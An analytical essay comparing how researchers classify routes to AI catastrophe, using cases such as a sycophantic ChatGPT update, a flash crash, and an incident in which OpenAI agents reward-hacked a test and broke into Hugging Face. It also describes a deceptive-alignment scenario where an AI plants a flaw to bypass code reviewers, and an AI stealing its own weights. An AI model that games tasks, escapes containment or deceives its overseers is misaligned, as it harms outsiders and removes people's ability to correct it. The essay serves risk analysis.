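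They are most hopeful about changes in how companies and governments manage AI. Slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and making companies liable for harm could all reduce the danger of both takeover and misuse. Checking who is buying access to powerful AI would help too, though mainly against misuse.

Their argument covers only a few techniques, and they admit that it is partly speculative. Nobody has measured how much alignment work adds to the risk of misuse. Such work also produced the refusals that the spies had to get around, so it could reduce misuse overall. Even if it increases the risk, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say it may still be worth doing, depending on how much it reduces the danger of takeover.

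The hardest choice is how widely to share powerful models. Publishing the weights helps independent safety researchers and stops a few companies from holding all the power, but it also gives the model to anyone like Asahara. For the most dangerous abilities, Davidson and his co-authors propose, as a compromise, that companies share access with several independent bodies, such as auditors and legislatures, but not with the public. Auditors could then look for secret loyalties, although each organisation with access would give thieves another place to try to steal the model.

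## Which routes to catastrophe depend on intent

Shoko Asahara tried to cause a catastrophe and failed. In most of the other cases, people caused harm, or may yet cause it, while pursuing ordinary goals.

| Case | What the actors wanted | Who foresaw the harm | Did an AI system aim at it? | Mechanism | Scale | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update | A more pleasant product | Staff knew the general risk but did not flag it in this version | No | Training on a proxy | A product with 500 million weekly users, for days | OpenAI withdrew it |
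| Pricing programs | Higher profits | Perhaps nobody at first, though owners can see it in their accounts | At high profits, not at harming customers | Programs punish price cuts or stop trying them | Local markets | No general remedy yet |
| Flash crash | To insure shares or to profit from trading | Nobody | No | Programs react to one another | A national stock market, for under half an hour | A five-second pause, then returning buyers |
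| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, and the agents a passing score | Some agents, but not OpenAI | At the break-in, as a means | Reward hacking that spread among agents | One company's data and credentials | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face shut out the rest |
| Token market | To study selection | The researchers, roughly | No | Selection for short answers | Simulated markets of 20 agents | The experiment finished |
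| Race among developers | To lead or keep up | Many insiders | Not necessary | Each company loses by slowing down alone | Possibly worldwide | It continues, with short pauses |
| Gradual loss of control | Cheaper goods and better services | Some researchers | Not necessary | Institutions stop needing people | Whole societies, if it happens | It has not happened |
| Attacks and coups | Mass death, secrets or power | The attackers | No, in the 2025 espionage campaign | People direct the harm | Thirteen deaths in Tokyo, and a handful of break-ins in 2025 | Anthropic banned the spies' accounts |

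A general safeguard can work even if nobody predicted the particular accident. The flash crash, which nobody foresaw, was over within half an hour, partly because CME already had a rule for sudden falls, whatever their cause. Many insiders expect harm from the race among AI developers, but the race continues, and a correct prediction achieves little if nobody can make the other developers stop.

The cases also differ in how many actors must cooperate to end the harm. OpenAI alone could withdraw its update and CME alone could halt E-mini trading, but no single company can end a race or high prices across a market. Even sole control isn't enough to prevent harm, since OpenAI alone controlled the test that led to the break-in.

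### Critch and Russell's five questions

Critch and Russell sort harms by who is accountable for them, using a decision tree modelled on the ones safety engineers use to trace failures. The tree covers every case, but they admit that this proves little, since sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. The tree is meant for harm to whole societies. The break-in and the token market were far too small to qualify, so this section places each where a larger version would go.

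Critch and Russell first ask whether one unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, is mainly accountable for creating the technology. If none is, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". They include the flash crash in this type, along with their story of automated companies that gradually escape human control. Pricing programs from separate suppliers are also Type 1. But if all the competing shops buy the same program, its supplier is a unified creator, and the remaining questions apply.

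Next they ask whether the creators expected a major impact on society. If not, the harm is Type 2, "bigger than expected", which includes laboratory leaks. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this type well because OpenAI did not expect a model it was testing to affect anyone outside. The token market would also be Type 2 if a company had used the market's prompts widely outside the laboratory.

Harm is Type 3, "worse than expected", when creators expect a large impact but not a substantial risk. The ChatGPT update is a good example. Two years earlier, Critch and Russell described a similar fictional case, in which an email assistant learns from which of its suggestions people send. The assistant does best when it makes users nervous about offending each other, so it slowly makes them more distrustful. People in the story take years to notice the problem, whereas OpenAI noticed within days.

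If the creators expected a substantial risk but didn't intend the AI to harm anyone, Critch and Russell classify the harm as Type 4, "willful indifference". Their example is a company whose automated tests show that it gains users by making them cause problems for one another. Some employees object, and one arranges an outside audit, but nobody can interpret the system well enough to prove anything. The states suing OpenAI are in effect arguing that ChatGPT's flattery was at least Type 4. Harm would also be Type 4 if a company trying to keep up with a rival released a model it believed was dangerous. The race itself is Type 1, because no single group created it, so the type depends on whether one is classifying the race or the model that does the damage.

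Finally, if the creators intended harm, Critch and Russell ask whether they were acting for a state. Criminals' weapons are Type 5 and states' weapons are Type 6. A president who used AI to seize power would be Type 6, and the head of an AI company who did so would be Type 5. The Chinese espionage campaign is harder to classify. Anthropic created Claude and intended no harm, but it knew that some customers would misuse it, so a strict reading of the questions makes the campaign Type 4, which seems wrong for an operation run by spies. Critch and Russell's own examples of weaponization include criminals who load delivery drones with explosives, so they probably mean to count whoever turns a product into a weapon as a creator. The tree doesn't cover Aum Shinrikyo, which used no AI.

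None of the five questions is about the AI system's aims, so an AI that attacks a company and a file that leaks from a laboratory can both be Type 2.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, do consider the system's part in the harm. They work at Google DeepMind and group risks by which safeguards would help:

- Misuse: a user deliberately has the AI cause harm, against the developer's wishes.
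- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the AI causes harm through a short series of outputs, without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

"Knowingly" has an unusually broad meaning here. An AI "knows" the reason for a harmful output if that reason is present in the system or its training, even if the AI couldn't put it into words. An AI that jokes about death to someone who, unknown to it, is at a funeral has made a mistake, because nothing in the system or its training contains the fact that makes the joke hurtful. It is misalignment if a model flatters people because its training rewarded flattery, since the reason is in the training.

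| Case | Critch and Russell | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update | Type 3, worse than expected | Misalignment |
| Pricing programs | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility | Structural risk, but a poor fit with few sellers |
| Flash crash | Type 1 | No good fit |
| Hugging Face break-in | Type 2, bigger than expected | Misalignment |
| Token market | Type 2 | Misalignment, if choosing prompts counts as training |
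| Race among developers | Type 1, or Type 4 for one company's model | Structural risk |
| Gradual loss of control | Type 1 | Structural risk |
| Espionage campaign | Type 6, state weaponization | Misuse |
| Coup by the head of an AI company | Type 5, criminal weaponization | Misuse, if the company did not want it |

The flash crash doesn't meet the definition of a structural risk, even though it seems like a textbook example. Shah and colleagues say that structural causes last long enough for people to counteract them, at least in principle, but the crash took minutes. One company might also have prevented it by choosing a different selling program. Germany's smallest petrol markets are hard to classify for a similar reason, since one station might have kept prices down by refusing to adopt the software.

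Another gap is a coup by the developer. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as going against what the developer wants, so neither definition applies if the developer seizes power using an AI that does exactly as it is told. Critch and Russell's tree includes this case because they ask about the creators' intentions.

Shah and colleagues say their four areas overlap and don't cover everything, so these gaps don't refute them. But anyone who uses the areas as a checklist could miss fast accidents between programs and crimes by the developers.

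### Laboratory leak, misalignment or malfunction?

The two classifications differ most on the Hugging Face incident. It is Type 2 under Critch and Russell's questions, based on what OpenAI expected, but misalignment under Shah and colleagues' definitions, based on what the agents knew. If the incident is treated as a Type 2 laboratory leak, OpenAI needs stronger containment. If the model is misaligned, OpenAI also needs to train it differently, since the next agent to find a gap in the containment may do the same thing.

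OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) instead attributes the attack to a malfunction. It is an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and does not represent the organisation's official views. "Malfunction" is a fair description of the isolation, which failed, but it is misleading for the agents, which worked well enough to carry out the attack.

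Outside commentators disagreed about whether the agents had "gone rogue". In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says they hadn't, because the AI did what it was asked to do and simply cheated. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that people who deny that this was a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point.

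Woodward was speaking in July, before OpenAI and METR published what the agents had written. Even so, his description is compatible with misalignment as Shah and colleagues define it. Under their definition, an AI doesn't have to rebel to be misaligned. It is misaligned if it cheats at its task and knowingly harms an outsider against its developer's wishes. Type 2 also correctly describes OpenAI's mistake, because the company misjudged how far the harm could reach, even though the agents chose to cause it.

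### How often is harm intentional?

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) at MIT applied this kind of classification to 1,612 risks from 65 published lists. They coded each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after people start using the system. They marked 34 percent as intentional and 35 percent as unintentional. The other 31 percent were unclear or could be either.

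That version dates from April 2025, according to the release history in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The collection has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 lists, as Slattery, Saeri and colleagues reported in *The AI risk repository* (2026).

The split is nearly even overall, but the lists mostly describe humans causing harm on purpose and AI systems causing it by accident. Among all the risks, 18 percent involve humans causing harm intentionally after release, and only 5 percent involve humans doing so unintentionally. For AI systems, the figures are 5 percent intentional and 15 percent unintentional. In the Hugging Face break-in, an AI chose the harmful act before the model was released, a combination found in less than 2 percent of the collection.

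These are shares of list entries, so they measure what researchers write about. A risk that twenty authors mention may appear twenty times, even if it is very unlikely.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines an intentional risk as one due to "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", and an unintentional risk as one due to an unexpected outcome. These definitions also don't properly accommodate foreseen side effects. If the owner of a data centre expects it to cause a water shortage but would gladly avoid that, the shortage is still intentional if the definition is read literally. The same problem arises when a company expects its race with a rival to cause harm and carries on. Two careful coders could reasonably classify such cases differently, so some of the most important cases for this question may be in either column.

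The same group, the MIT AI Risk Initiative, also tracks harm that has already happened, using reports in the public AI Incident Database. It tags about half of the reported incidents as intentional. That share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Much of the rise in intentional harm therefore probably comes from scams and deepfakes.

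People submit these reports voluntarily, which favours harm that somebody notices. A family that loses its savings to a voice-cloning scam knows it was cheated, but a driver who pays two cents too much for petrol because of a pricing program is unlikely to find out. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents of each kind in a year, and people report 10 percent of the scams and 3 percent of the overcharging. The database then contains 100 scams and 30 cases of overcharging, so 77 percent of its incidents are intentional, although the true share is half. If news coverage of deepfakes leads people to report 30 percent of the scams, the share in the database rises to 91 percent, even though the number of incidents of each kind is the same.

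A language model does the tagging, and the MIT group says the model's tags match experts' tags about as well as two experts' tags match each other. The group recommends treating the patterns as indicative. The figures are good evidence that deliberate misuse of AI is common, but poor evidence of how much harm happens without intent, especially harm spread thinly over many people.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

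Past incidents can't show how likely a catastrophe is, so *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

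Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to civilisation like the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that nobody would add new safeguards, and again assuming that governments and organisations would adopt practical, cost-effective ones.

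| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | With practical safeguards | Must a person want the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | No, but a person may |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Usually |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | No, but a person may |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% | No |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | No |

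The rows can't be split into one total for risks that need a malicious person and another for the rest, because the categories mix causes and overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm through malicious people, misaligned AI or plain failure, so its 21.5 percent can't be assigned to either total. It also overlaps with weapons. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI that helps somebody make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both headings. Competitive dynamics is both a risk and a cause of other risks, since a rushed release might lead to an attack, an accident or a misaligned system. A single disaster could therefore count under all three categories.

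Even if every estimate were right, the chance of at least one catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, weapons or competition could be from 21.5 percent, if the three risks describe the same events, to 59.1 percent, if they can never coincide. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of at least 10 percent, and these chances add up to at least 180 percent, which can't be a probability. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint estimate and warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

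The individual figures are also uncertain. The experts study AI risk professionally and rated their own specialities, which may have inflated their estimates, and specialists often give higher chances of extreme events than forecasters with good track records. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, though for a far higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths. The financial threshold here is low. Critch and Russell put the fall in share values during the flash crash at over a trillion dollars, ten times the threshold, although nearly all of it was recovered within the hour. The estimates could also be too low, because the experts answered before the much more capable models of 2026 appeared.

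The ranking is more useful than the percentages. These specialists ranked risks that need no malicious person close to those that usually do, so they don't think stopping malicious people would be enough.

### What each route needs

The fact that nobody wants a disaster will prevent it only if someone foresees it, is able to stop it, has enough reason to, and acts in time. Routes to catastrophe differ in which of these conditions fails.

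Terrorist attacks need a human who wants the harm, and coups need one who wants power and accepts harm as a means. The inference therefore fails at its first premise, that no one wants the outcome. A defender might still prevent the attack, so at least one of the four conditions must also fail. In the case of Aum Shinrikyo, defenders didn't act in time. A company that has published a model's weights would lack the power to prevent an attack.

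An AI system with unwanted aims could cause a catastrophe even if everyone involved meant well. Shah and colleagues worry most about "deceptive alignment", in which a system pursues a long-term goal of its own, knows that people don't share it, and deliberately takes power away from them. In their example, developers reward an AI for each piece of code they accept. The AI learns to want its code accepted, whatever its quality, and behaves well until the developers give it more freedom. Then it plants a flaw that lets it bypass the reviewers.

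On this route, people lose foresight first, because the system hides its goal. If it can also resist being switched off, they lose the power to stop it. Shah and colleagues think AI will very probably learn to plan and that flawed rewards are very common. They are least sure whether such rewards produce long-term goals, which they had not yet seen in 2025. The agents at Hugging Face are a weaker example, because they pursued a test score and many wrote openly about what they were doing. Even so, OpenAI's leaders lacked foresight in that case too.

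Indifference is enough to cause some harms. A company may expect its product to hurt people and be able to withdraw it, but lack a strong enough reason to do so because the profit is larger than the share of the damage it bears. The Delphi results suggest that this could be common, because the experts judged users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks but held developers and governments most responsible for preventing them.

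Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, divide risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. They regard corporate indifference and races as amplifiers that make all three worse, so indifference isn't a separate route in their scheme. That is right about a company that neglects security, because the neglect leads to harm only if a thief exploits it. But a chatbot can slowly make its users dependent without a thief or an AI with aims of its own, so Critch and Russell are right to give indifference a place. A company in a race may not be indifferent. If it would gladly slow down together with its rivals, its main problem is that it can't make them do so.

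The remaining routes need neither malice, nor an AI with unwanted aims, nor indifference. The flash crash happened this way, and a gradual loss of control could too. Prices can also stay high this way, at least until the owners notice and decide to keep the money. Usually people lack the power to prevent the harm, because no single actor can stop what many are doing together. In the crash, people also failed to foresee the harm, and in a gradual loss of control they might also act too late. The ChatGPT update belongs here too because GPT-4o was not pursuing a goal, although Shah and colleagues would call it misalignment. The only failure there was that people did not foresee the problem, and they recognized it shortly after the release.

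One disaster can also combine several routes. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights. In a simpler case, a terrorist group might steal model weights from a company that had neglected security to beat a rival. That attack depends on both the group's desire for mass death and the company's neglect, so better security could prevent it even if nobody knew the group existed.
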